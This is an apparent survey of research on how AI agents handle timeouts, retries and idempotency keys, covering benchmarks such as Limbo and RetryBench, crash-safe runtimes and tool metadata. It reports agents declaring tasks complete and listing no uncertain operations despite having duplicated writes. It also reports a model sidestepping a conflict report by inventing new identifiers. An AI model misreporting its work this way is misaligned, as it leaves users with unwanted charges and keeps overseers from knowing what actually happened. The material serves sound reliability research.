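Waiting works better than idempotency keys, as these agents use them, if the delay is short and its limit is known. If delays vary widely, even an hour's wait is too short in 18% of these worlds, because the original write takes effect later than that. Li chose this distribution of delays, so the exact percentages would differ for another service, but any fixed wait fails when the delay is longer than the wait.

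A policy given the exact finish time of each request reached 99% and averaged 19.5 minutes per run. Agents with idempotency keys came within 7 points of that in under a minute, because an agent with a key can retry without first finding out what happened to the earlier request.

In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on Li's result by giving a planning program the service's time limits and a full list of possible outcomes and delays. They distinguish the time limit for requests already accepted from the limit for later attempts, because a retry can also be slow. Two locally run models safely completed 30 of 58 cases with the planner's advice and 9 with the evidence alone. Most real services don't publish as much information as the planner was given.

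### Retries and checks in the harness

Li also tested a harness that automatically retries up to three times after a timeout, server error or rate limit. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because whenever the acknowledgement of a write without an idempotency key was lost, the harness duplicated the write before any error reached the model.

By the usual measures of success and efficiency, this was the best of the nine setups Li compared, and a developer who looked only at those would have switched the retries on. Every model still completed all its tasks, and the agents made 6.6 tool calls per run instead of 8.7, used about 30% fewer tokens and took less than half the simulated time.

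A harness can check whether a write succeeded before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that does this. The wrapper sends each write with a key. If the outcome is unclear, it waits briefly and runs a check written for that task. If the check returns "true", the wrapper treats the write as successful. If it returns "false", the wrapper sends the write again with the same key, and if it returns "unknown", the wrapper waits and checks again. The check covers the details that matter, such as an invoice's amount, because a half-finished write can leave an incomplete record.

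Tests of the wrapper used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks: activating a customer and recording an invoice. Across 300 simulated runs, tools timed out, returned outdated data, completed only part of the work or met conflicting changes. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Success on the first task rose from 64% to 100%.

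The comparison overstates the wrapper's advantage, though, because the prompt told the unaided agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test at the medium fault level, checking without ever retrying did slightly better than the full wrapper, with duplicates in about 20% of runs instead of 28%. The keys also have a weakness, because Mansoor and colleagues compute them partly from the time of the call, rounded to an interval. If the model itself repeats a call in a later interval, the new call gets a different key.

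Li rebuilt this wrapper in Limbo, where it made almost no difference to strong models. Exactly-once success went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6-sol and stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, while MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved from 59% to 62%. The strong models were already checking before they retried, and the wrapper's check can't detect a request in progress any better than theirs can.

A more elaborate guard also attaches idempotency keys where tools accept them, checks again after the documented lag, and blocks repeats that nobody can verify. It raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash to 76% but made GPT-6-sol slightly worse. The guard included a message to the model that any identical retry would be preceded by a check. GPT-6-sol then asked the operator in 3% of late-commit runs instead of 12%, and its duplicates under late commits rose from 50% to 71%.

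No wrapper could have solved the whole problem. Li gave one version perfect knowledge of every request in progress, and its exactly-once success was still only 87%, almost entirely because of redelivered writes that accept no key. When every write accepted a key and the guard attached it, exactly-once success reached 99%.

The choice of harness made little difference. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI produced duplicates in 27%, 29% and 30% of runs, compared with 26% for the simple harness. Li gave them all the same instructions and restricted them to Limbo's tools, which removed some of the differences they would show in practice.

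### What task success and final reports leave out

Without a wrapper, all four models in this comparison had a task success rate of 100%, rounded to the nearest percentage point, but their exactly-once success rates were 79%, 77%, 74% and 59%. A benchmark that reported only task success would make them look equally reliable, even though the worst model duplicated writes about twice as often as the best.

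Some of this gap comes from Li's lenient definition of task success, which ignores duplicates that remain at the end. Existing graders can be lenient too. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites a finding that τ²-bench's scorer accepts a duplicated refund.

In Limbo's fault-free runs, the agents made no duplicate writes, so a benchmark whose tools always reply would have shown no problem with them, even with a perfect effect ledger. Scoring exactly-once success can also miss errors, because an agent that retries without checking passes if the first attempt happened to fail. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore scores the decision to retry as well as its result.

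The agents' own reports are not a reliable way to detect duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no uncertain operations. These figures combine two different cases. After a redelivery, the agent has seen only "success" and has no reason to report a problem, but after a timeout and an empty list, it knows that one of its requests is unaccounted for and could report that.

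### How far the numbers apply

Limbo simulates its services and uses twelve task templates for all runs, so the results for individual models are uncertain. GPT-6-astra's 25% under late commits, for example, has a 95% interval from 13% to 42%. Li planned the main experiment and its hypotheses in advance. The work added later is exploratory, including the tests of waiting and of keys on every write, and the separate variance figures of 53% and 81%.

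The instruction to do everything exactly once makes agents more careful than they might be in ordinary use. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that agents can resolve by checking, and from 58% to 71% under late commits. Most of the first increase came from the weaker models. In another set of runs, removing the statements about lag from the tool descriptions raised duplicates from 22% to 34%.

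Limbo also injects its faults deliberately, so it can't show how often real agents would run into them. Trofimov and Novikov looked for failures that occurred naturally in recorded runs of AppWorld, where agents write blocks of code that call several tools. If a block crashes on its third call, the first two may already have taken effect, and the agent often rewrites the block and runs it all again. From a random sample of such cases, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of recoveries did lasting harm, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping application.

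They also found that the model used keys less reliably than Li's models did. In a 17-case pilot, an open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to label each write with an identifier so that repeats would have no effect. It tended to give the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote the code, and the identifiers didn't measurably reduce harm. The pilot is small and the model is much weaker than those in Limbo's key experiment, but rewriting a whole block may also make it harder to track which calls are repeats.

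A harness could instead compute the identifier from the content of each call. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in the sample, this would have caught all the damaging writes in about half (14 to 18, depending on how strictly the harness compared calls). But in 30 cases it would also have matched writes that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had emptied. A third of the harmful recoveries weren't duplicates, so an idempotency key would not have stopped them. In these, the agent deleted something the user wanted to keep or ordered the wrong product.

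## RetryBench: telling a justified retry from a lucky one

Counting effects, as Limbo's grader does, doesn't distinguish a justified retry from a blind one that worked only because the first attempt had failed. Counting only duplicates doesn't help, since an agent that never retries makes none. *RetryBench* therefore grades the decision by what the agent could have known, and separately works out the decision's outcome in each situation the agent might have been in.

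You Liu, Yue Liu and Quanchao Lu built the test from four software tasks: starting an automated build, opening an issue, publishing a release and posting a review comment. In each task, the model is told that its call timed out and that a lookup found nothing. It then makes one choice. In the main version, it can retry without a key, retry with a key it supplies, wait, leave the matter unresolved, or stop and declare the task complete.

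### When a retry is justified

A retry is admissible in two cases. Either the service enforces a key that makes the repeat harmless, or the evidence proves that the first attempt is over and had no effect. In symbols:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c): [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

Here a is the proposed retry, including its key if it has one; o is what the agent has observed; and c is the contract, meaning what the tool guarantees about keys and lookups. W(o, c) is the set of hidden worlds consistent with both o and c. ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for every".

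ProtectedReplay holds only if the retry carries the original request's key, repeats the same operation with the same contents, and arrives while the service still stores the key. Without that protection, a retry is justified only if every world in the set is terminal (the first attempt has ended and can't take effect later) and effect-free (it changed nothing). Even one unlikely world in which the attempt is still running rules out the retry. The set must also contain at least one world, because a claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true. If the observation contradicts the contract, the agent should report the contradiction and not treat it as permission to retry.

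By this rule, an empty list of charges isn't enough to justify repeating a charge that the agent sent without an idempotency key. The retry is justified if the service guarantees limits on how late a charge can commit and how long it can then take to appear in the list, and the agent waited for both limits to pass before checking the list.

For tools without keys, Mansoor and colleagues accept a weaker standard, a check that finds no success, and acknowledge that this leaves a "small window" for duplicates. Li's proof implies that the window may not be small when commits are late. Zhu and colleagues' recovery planner follows a principle closer to RetryBench's. It continues when the evidence and the contract support doing so, and otherwise keeps the outcome marked as unknown or hands the case over.

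RetryBench's permission score measures whether the agent kept to the requirement of exactly one effect, not whether breaking it would have been worthwhile. A sensible engineer might retry an automated build at once, because a second build wastes some computing time while a missing one may hold up a release, but RetryBench would still mark that retry as unsupported.

### One decision in three hidden worlds

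When a lookup finds nothing, the first attempt may have ended without running, may still be running, or may have finished without showing up in the lookup yet. The simulator applies the model's single decision in all three cases, lets the original request finish, and counts the effects.

| Decision | Admissible retry? | Never ran | Still running | Finished, lookup out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
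| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 effect, complete | 1 effect, complete | 1 effect, complete |
| Retry with another key or none | No | 1 effect, complete | 2 effects | 2 effects |
| Wait or leave unresolved | Not a retry | 0 effects, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved |
| Stop and declare complete | Not a retry | 0 effects, wrongly declared complete | 1 effect, complete | 1 effect, complete |

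An unprotected retry always adds one effect, so the task is done once if the original never ran and twice in the other two worlds, where the original also takes effect. Waiting adds no effect, so the task is left undone in the first world and done once in the others. Waiting also brings no new information in this test, which makes it equivalent to giving up.

RetryBench reports permission, effects and completion separately because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. Completion requires exactly one effect and a decision that closes the task. This score can reward luck, because an agent that always stops would complete the task in two of the three worlds without any evidence. RetryBench doesn't score whether a claim of completion was justified. No model in the main studies chose to stop, so this didn't affect the results.

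### How the name of a key changes the decision

The main experiment tested whether a model still uses the right key when it also sees a useless one. A model could encounter such a key in practice if a tool log or a retrieved example contained the key of an unrelated operation.

The prompt included the original request's key and the service's rules. The service merges requests with the same key and contents, even while the first is still running, and remembers keys for 24 hours. It doesn't merge requests with different keys, so both can take effect. The lookup may be out of date, and the original request may still take effect. Retrying with the original key was therefore always safe. Liu and colleagues then added one line describing a decoy key and varied only its wording, apart from swapping which key was the original and which was the decoy. The table shows the 40 decisions that GPT-5.6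 Luna, an OpenAI model, made with each wording.

| Description of the decoy | Reused the original key | Used the decoy | Left unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No decoy shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, reused the original key in all 40 decisions with every wording.

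Testing in only one world can overstate an agent's performance. In the "Candidate recovery key" row, Luna would have completed 21 of the 40 tasks in the world used by most fault-injection tests, where a timed-out write never ran, but 11 of those successes would have been luck. It would have completed only 10 in either of the other worlds. Counting only duplicates can miss safe retries that an agent passes up. Neither "Alternative key string" nor "Unrelated key string" led to duplicates, but with "Unrelated key string" Luna passed up a safe retry in 18 of 40 decisions.

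The pattern held when Liu and colleagues tried three new phrasings of each kind. Out of 120 decisions for each kind, Luna reused the original key in 27 when the decoy was called some kind of "recovery key", 113 when it had a neutral name, and 93 when its name marked it as unrelated. Small differences in wording still mattered, with Luna reusing the original key 39 times out of 40 for "not suggested for use" but only 25 times out of 40 for "not an endorsement".

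The label "recovery key" was misleading because it sounds like the key to use for a recovery, so this isn't just sensitivity to formatting. The contract in the same prompt still gave Luna enough information to ignore the label.

### What this means for tool descriptions

The results suggest that an environment should label each key by the request it belongs to, not by a purpose it might serve. Leaving the stray key out is more reliable than adding a disclaimer, because some disclaimers made Luna give up on a safe retry. A designer may still want stray keys in the test, since real logs contain them, but should include them deliberately and vary the wording of their labels. With a single wording, a benchmark can't distinguish a model that misunderstands keys from one that misread a label.

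Tool descriptions should also state what the tool guarantees. In Limbo, for example, Li's descriptions name the one social platform that honours idempotency keys. General advice to agents should be equally precise. In one condition, Li told agents never to repeat an irreversible action without confirming that the earlier attempt "did not take effect". An agent could take an empty list as confirmation, retry, and create a duplicate when the first attempt commits late. RetryBench's rule suggests telling agents to confirm instead that the earlier attempt has ended and can no longer take effect, though nobody has tested whether agents follow this stricter wording better.

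If a description leaves the guarantees out, a grader can't fairly call a retry a violation. For this reason, Liu and colleagues reported how often models retried in their second experiment without judging whether they should have. The prompt in that experiment offered no key and at most described the evidence as "weak". The order of the options affected how often models retried. With the word "weak" in the prompt, Terra retried in 79% of decisions when "retry" came first in the list and 97% when it came later. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 56% and 78%. Most of the difference came from the build and review-comment tasks, and its cause is unknown. An environment that offers a fixed menu of actions should therefore shuffle their order.

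These results come from four tasks and from phrasings that the researchers picked, and only Luna showed the wording effect. The models also ran with reasoning switched off and at most 256 tokens of output, so they might do better if they could reason first. The 24-hour limit exists only in the prompt, so keys never expire in the service.

A model's decision at one step also doesn't reliably predict how it will behave over a whole run. In a supporting test, Sol seemed very cautious, leaving the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In Limbo, where agents could make up to 40 tool calls, a model with the same name duplicated 65% of late-committing writes. The tasks and settings differ, but a model that declines to retry at one step can still send the write again a few steps later.

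### Keeping the hidden world hidden

These tests work only if the agent can't tell which world it is in. RetryBench ensures this by collecting one answer before any world is chosen and replaying it in every world, so neither a random seed nor a log can reveal the world to the model. *RetryBench* credits the idea of a shared response to Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which scores the same response in a world where the action happened and in one where it didn't. Sun's test also covers checking the status and retrying with a stable key. Liu and colleagues added requests that are still running and lookups that are out of date.

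Replaying one answer is harder when the agent can investigate, because what it sees next depends on the state of the world. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead runs each task separately in two worlds. In twelve types of task, such as booking travel or processing a return, the first call that changes something returns an ambiguous status. The operation has taken effect in one world but not in the other. The agent can find out which by investigating, and the test is whether it does. The agent can act only through the task's tools, while the grader reads the event log outside the agent's loop.

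Across fifteen open-weight models, agents completed 70 of 180 ordinary runs of these tasks. In the tests with an ambiguous status, they completed almost as many (67 of 180) in the world where the operation had gone through, but only 14 of 180 in the other world. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply occurred, the agent neither successfully checked the state nor successfully retried. Doing nothing is enough if the operation has already gone through, so the lucky agents here were mostly those that didn't act. Testing only runs where the operation had taken effect would therefore have suggested that ambiguous replies do almost no harm.

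Abhishek Sharma's *FinalityBench* pairs some tasks so that different situations look the same across several sources of evidence. The agent handles one order using the records of a payment processor, a ledger, an order system and a bank. Messages about the payment reach these systems late, twice, out of order or not at all. Of the 321 tasks, 90 form 45 twin pairs. The payment will settle in one twin and fail in the other, so the shop should ship the goods only in the first. When the agent takes over, the four systems' records are identical in both twins except for identifiers, and even the authoritative query returns "unknown".

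Sharma checked this under all five random seeds used in the evaluation. The guarantee covers only the moment when the agent takes over. Sharma hasn't ruled out that an agent that waits or reads the systems again could notice a difference before either payment resolves.

At first, the twins had different delays and faults in records the agent could see. A successful payment sends messages to four systems and a failed one to a single system, and the simulator drew random numbers only for systems that received a message, so the twins used different random numbers. Sharma fixed this by drawing the numbers for every system and by basing each decision to reorder two messages on their identities instead of their position in the queue. Before the fixes, only one of the 45 pairs looked identical under all five seeds, even after an average of 47 attempts with new seeds. Afterwards, every pair did so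 on the first attempt. An early version also let reordered messages arrive before the events they described, which revealed the outcome directly.

One of the nine rule-based programs Sharma tested ships as soon as the ledger shows an entry for the payment, although that entry appears before anyone knows whether the payment will settle. The program had the second-highest accuracy, 65.7%, because most payments do settle, but it came last when Sharma averaged the money lost over both twins in each pair.

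Scoring in money also answers the objection that a strict rule ignores costs, but the result depends on whose losses are counted. FinalityBench sets the cost of goods at 60% of the order's value, so shipping a 100-dollar order that is never paid for costs the shop 60 dollars. If the agent charges the customer twice for a delivered order, the formula cancels the extra 100 dollars against what the shop owes the customer, so it deducts only a 25-dollar dispute fee and leaves out the customer's 100-dollar loss.

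## What the software around the model can guarantee after a crash

RetryBench tests whether a model makes the right decision about a retry. In many products, though, ordinary code in the harness makes that decision. If that code is reliable, a benchmark that compares models could reasonably leave retries out.

### The case for leaving retries to the runtime

The runtime is the part of a harness that carries out actions and records them. Unlike the model, it can write to disk that it is about to charge a customer, so the record survives a crash that destroys the conversation. It can also resend a request with exactly the same bytes and create an idempotency key without relying on the model to remember it. Temporal's *Activity Definition*, part of the manual for a platform that runs long-lived programs, suggests combining the identifier of the run with the identifier of the step. This key stays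 the same on every retry of a payment and differs from the keys of other runs.

Some runtimes also save the model's output. This matters because, according to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), rerunning an agent's task after a crash produces different output, and the new tool calls may repeat side effects. The paper proposes logging every model output and tool response. Restate's *durable ai loops fault tolerance across frameworks and without handcuffs* describes a commercial version that restores the results of completed model and tool calls after a crash and continues from there.

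Models are less dependable with keys. Trofimov and Novikov cite a study called Rubicon, in which models used new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. In their own pilot, the software reported a conflict three times because the model was repeating finished work, and each time the model avoided the conflict by choosing a new identifier. The stronger models in Li's study rarely changed a key, but they sometimes left it off the first attempt. If developers shouldn't have models manage keys, a benchmark has little reason to grade models on how well they do it.

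However, vendors' guarantees are too weak for this argument. According to *What is idempotency?*, Temporal guarantees only that a step runs at least once, and Mistral AI's *Activities* requires steps to be safe to run again. AWS offers a stricter mode, which records that a step has started and, after an interruption, raises an error instead of running the step again. But this mode covers only one attempt, and a retry rule can still start another. The runtime therefore depends on the service to check its idempotency keys.

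### Changing the runtime while the model stays fixed

Song Xu's *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* measures how much a runtime can achieve by itself. For each of 24 cases, Xu collected two responses from each of two models, 96 in all, and then replayed them through different runtimes. No model ran during the trials, so differences in the results can't come from the model. Each response requests one of three operations, which are adding an alert to a list, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case from one state to another. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, with ten kinds of fault. A separate effect ledger recorded what really happened at the target, the simulated service that carries out the operations.

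The full runtime handles an action in six steps:

1. It checks that the agent has permission for the action.
2. It saves a record of the action to disk and marks it as in progress.
3. It computes an idempotency key from the action's identifier and contents, so every attempt at the same action carries the same key.
4. It sends the request. The target stores the key and does not carry out a second request with the same key.
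5. It saves evidence of the result in a log that reveals tampering, and only then marks the action as complete.
6. After a crash, it looks for saved evidence that the action finished. If there is none, it asks the target whether the action took effect. This last step is called reconciliation. If the target can't tell, the action stays unresolved.

Suppose the runtime crashes just after a payment service has charged a customer 100 dollars. On restart, it finds a charge marked in progress and no saved reply. It queries the payment service, confirms that the charge went through, and marks it complete. With steps 1 to 5 alone, the customer would still pay only once, but the shop wouldn't know whether to ship the goods.

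Xu compared this runtime with three simpler ones, which have no idempotency keys and no way to recover after a crash. The counts are per platform and were the same on both platforms.

| Runtime | Unauthorised actions carried out | Repeated effects after a crash or replay | Operations per second, Windows | Operations per second, Linux |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No permission check, nothing saved to disk | 100 of 100 | 117 of 200 | 20.6 | 319 |
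| Permission check added | 0 of 100 | 117 of 200 | 21.5 | 319 |
| Permissions and a log saved to disk | 0 of 100 | 117 of 200 | 11.7 | 163 |
| Full runtime | 0 of 100 | 0 of 200 | 3.0 | 42 |

The drop from 117 repeated effects to none supports the case for the runtime, because the model's responses were identical. The permission check added no measurable overhead. An ordinary log didn't prevent any repeats.

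### Preventing duplicates is not the same as recovering

Xu then removed parts of the full runtime. Without reconciliation, the target's key check still prevented repeated effects, but it didn't report the first effect to the runtime. The runtime therefore couldn't determine what had happened in any of the 100 trials where it crashed after the action took effect. When Xu instead removed the saved record of each action and the steps that depend on it, there were again no repeated effects, but successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300.

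A later set of trials tested lost and delayed replies. The simpler runtimes repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full runtime in none. The simpler runtimes repeated all 32 alerts and all 34 ticket updates, but none of the 34 case changes. A request to change a case specifies the state the case must already be in. If a request to move a case from "open" to "escalated" has succeeded, the target rejects an identical second request because the case is no longer open. The exchange tool in τ-bench has the same protection.

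This protection needs no key, but it can fail if somebody reopens the case between the two requests, because the second request can then succeed too. The caller also gets a rejection for an action that worked, and the outcome remained uncertain for the simpler runtimes in all 100 trials, including those with case changes. Repeated effects are not always harmful. Xu counts a second identical ticket update as a repeat, even though it may leave the ticket unchanged.

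### What the records cost

The full runtime completed about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. On Windows, its median time per operation was about 91 milliseconds longer, which hardly matters to an agent whose model takes several seconds per response. Its slowest operations matter more, since the 95th-percentile time rose by 1.3 seconds. Xu didn't measure the safeguards separately, and the Windows machine wrote to an external USB drive, so the figures don't show how much each one slows the runtime.

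Strict record-keeping can also stop work that has succeeded. When Xu made the runtime fail to save its evidence, 75 of 100 actions per platform stayed unresolved, because the runtime doesn't mark an action as complete without evidence. In 25 trials, the simplest runtime and the full runtime each carried out the action once, but the simplest finished normally while the full one never marked the action as complete. A company that must prove every payment might accept this, but one that sends routine alerts might prefer to continue without the evidence.

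The study is also small, despite its thousands of trials. The 96 responses contain only 42 different requests, and the tests of lost replies used 12 of the 24 cases. The full runtime did better in eight of those 12 and tied in the other four. Xu's team built the runtimes, the target and the checker, and each trial ran on a single machine. The Windows and Linux results confirm that one implementation behaves consistently, but they aren't independent replications. In the trials with lost replies, the action had always taken effect before the reply was lost, so reconciliation could find it, which is easier than handling an action that commits late.

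Frozen responses also can't show what a live model does next, such as whether it requests the charge again after reading "outcome unknown". The message's wording can strongly affect that decision. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested agents after a guard had blocked a write that was no longer safe to make. Agents retried the write after 48.2% of blocks when the runtime reported only that the record's version had changed and let them read a copy of the data, but after only 1.6% when it named the failed condition and gave the current value. The guard stayed in force throughout, so the difference came from how the models reacted to the message.

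### Two incidents in a cryptocurrency service

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes two incidents in a live service where agents trade cryptocurrency on a schedule or in response to outside signals. On 30 April 2026, an agent had to exchange 200 USDT, a currency tied to the dollar, for bitcoin. The wallet software reported that the exchange had failed, so the agent tried again. Both exchanges went through, three minutes apart, and the user spent 400 USDT.

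The next day, an outside system sent the service a webhook, an automatic message that tells a program to act. The service received it and started an agent to rebalance a portfolio. But a proxy between the two systems returned a 502 error, so the sender repeated the same message eight seconds later. Yin explains that without a check for duplicates, the repeat would have either started a second run or received a conflict error. The paper doesn't report a second trade.

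The two incidents need different remedies. After the first incident, the developers required agents to confirm that a transaction is absent from the blockchain before repeating it. This check would have prevented the double exchange, because the original transaction was already on the blockchain. But Li's proof shows that the check isn't enough if the original transaction can still go through later.

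No such check by the agent would help with the webhook, because the duplicate message arrives before the agent starts. Two runs could each use their own key correctly and still rebalance the portfolio twice. The developers therefore made the receiving software store a hash of each message and its sender for 30 seconds and answer any repeat with the first response. A repeat that arrives after 30 seconds still starts a new run. A test environment that always starts with one task and one agent can't reproduce this failure.

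### Holding back actions that nobody can undo

Xu's runtime sends each action as soon as the agent requests it. Another approach is to wait until the whole task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction, a set of actions that should either all take effect or all be cancelled. Suppose an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds back the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. If everything succeeds, and no other agent's earlier work on the same bookings is still pending, it sends the email.

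Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on τ-bench's shop with GPT-4.1, making 30% of calls fail. Agents with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished work. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the later steps did about as well, with 16 tasks, while the other methods completed at most 2.

The difference from checkpoints was clearer in a second test. In 500 trials, something went wrong before the agent completed the task, so its email should not have gone out.

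| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No transaction | 500 |
| Undo earlier actions after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email assigned to the wrong class | 300 |

Atomix also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods also sent no emails by mistake, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much depends on the developer correctly declaring which actions are irreversible. Atomix also can't hold back an action whose result the agent needs during the task. For example, if an agent must read a customer's answer before booking, its question can't wait in a queue until the booking is done.

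*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a whole task. It makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds emails and other outside actions in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole task, including where the data in each message came from. This can reveal, for instance, that a harmless-looking summary contains information from a file of passwords.

Cordon blocked the harmful action in all 45 of the team's risky workflows, compared with 14 for checks modelled on existing defences. These workflows involved leaked secrets, unsafe changes and mass deletions, so the result is little evidence of how well Cordon prevents duplicate actions. In 15 trials where an agent damaged local files, Cordon undid the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work every time. When the files were reset and cleaned with Git instead,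 the agent could continue in 12 of the 15. On τ-bench, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference that Chen and colleagues attribute to chance. When users approved every flagged action, the risky workflows took an average of 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6.

Holding actions back doesn't remove the uncertainty of a lost reply. An outbox must eventually send its email, and the runtime may crash before it receives a reply showing whether the email went out. Cordon resends the email only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it records what is known about the attempt for someone to review. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise don't claim that Atomix guarantees exactly-once execution after a crash. If a transaction contains two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and no runtime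 can then undo the first.

### What to test at each level

A benchmark of models can leave out failures that the runtime resolves by itself, but it should include those that a runtime can't resolve, because the model may have to decide what happens next. The runtime needs its own test, which uses recorded model responses so that testers can repeatedly crash the software at the same point. A third test should run the model and runtime together, since neither of the first two shows how a model reacts to a particular runtime's messages.

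| What the test measures | What stays fixed | What changes | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Runtime, tools and faults | Model | Whether it keeps the same key, checks the evidence and reports unknown outcomes |
| Runtime | Recorded model responses | Runtime and the point of the crash | Repeated effects, lost effects, unresolved actions and speed |
| Whole system | Tasks and outside faults, including duplicate requests | The combination of model and runtime | Exactly-once success, unresolved actions and how often a person has to step in |

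Yin gave agents 60 risky or unclear requests, with and without the wallet's safeguards. The safeguards raised the pass rate from 10.2% to 81.7% with Claude, but only from 56.7% to 60.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which usually declined to act even without them. The comparison is rough, because the tests without safeguards stopped at the first action the model proposed. Still, a developer who tested only one model could have judged the safeguards essential or nearly useless, depending on the model.

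A model can also score well when the runtime around it is faulty. A model that always checks before repeating a charge passes its own test, but in Limbo the harness's automatic retries duplicated writes before any error reached the model. A careless model can seem safe if the runtime resolves every timeout before the model sees it, until a developer moves the model to a runtime that doesn't.

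## What tools declare about repeating a call

To decide well whether to retry a call after a timeout, a model or runtime needs information about how the tool handles repeated requests. When another company runs the tool, that information has to come from the tool's own declarations. The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting tools to models, lets a tool declare very little about repeated calls.

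### Four hints

A client in the harness asks a server for its list of tools. Each tool has a name, a text description and an input schema, which specifies the arguments it accepts. Since March 2025, servers have been able to add four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The maintainers explained the hints and their possible uses in a March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | What it tells the client | Value if omitted | What a client might do if the answer is yes |
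| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether the tool's changes can destroy something instead of only adding | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether a repeat with the same arguments is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

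By default, a tool without hints counts as one that writes, may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat. Clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

The destructive hint is a poor guide to retries. According to the Model Context Protocol software reference, a tool is non-destructive if it only adds things. `charge_customer` adds a payment, so it could accurately be labeled non-destructive. Deleting a file is destructive, but repeating the deletion does no further harm. A client that warns users only about destructive calls would not warn them about a second charge.

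All four hints are advisory. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the maintainers first discussed hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The maintainers left each client to decide how to do so.

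The maintainers now distinguish hints, which are useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are useful only if they are true. Permission to repeat a payment should therefore be a contract, because a wrong answer costs the customer 100 dollars. The idempotent hint is good enough for a weather lookup, or for a company's client calling the company's own servers.

### Why a yes-or-no hint is not a key

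Customers sometimes intentionally make the same purchase twice, so a charge tool can usefully meet the hint's definition only if it takes a key. The server can then correctly set the hint to "yes", because "the same arguments" includes the same key. But an agent that sees only the "yes" might leave out an optional key, or make up a new one for the retry, and charge the customer twice.

The hint also doesn't specify which argument holds the idempotency key, how long the service keeps each key, or whether the service marks stored replies as replays. The server code of AdCP, a protocol for buying advertising, marks them.

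Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that a tool can declare its idempotency key argument only in its input schema, not in its hints. A model may understand an argument called `idempotency_key`, but a client written for all tools has no standard field to look for. MarlzRana (2026), a developer, proposed adding one in *wip*, but the proposal was closed without being adopted.

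### Tasks, and how a handle gets lost

Hints describe a tool in general, but a client that has lost a reply needs to know what happened to that particular call. *SEP-1686* (Bansal and Chang, 2025) proposed tasks for this purpose. The server replies to a tool call with a handle, an identifier that the client can use to check on the work and collect the result later. Tasks are mainly for jobs that run for minutes or hours, such as large test suites, where losing the result would otherwise mean running the job again.

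In the original proposal, the client generated the identifier, which would have worked much like an idempotency key. If the client received no reply, it could resend the request with the same identifier. The server could then detect the duplicate and return an error, although the proposal didn't require this check. Bansal and Chang warned that if servers generated the identifiers, a client would have "no safe way to retry" after a timeout, because the retry might create a duplicate.

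The November 2025 revision introduced tasks as an experimental feature, but Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) has the server create the identifier. The handle can therefore get lost like any other reply:

1. The client requests the 100-dollar charge as a task.
2. The server creates task A, starts the charge and sends back the handle.
3. The network drops the reply, so the client never learns about task A.
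4. The client sends the request again. The server creates task B, and the customer pays 200 dollars.

Trofimov and Novikov conclude that a task moves the unknown outcome one request earlier without removing it. This still helps with an hour-long job, because the handle should arrive soon after the request, and the client can then check on the job any number of times. It helps much less with a charge that takes a fraction of a second.

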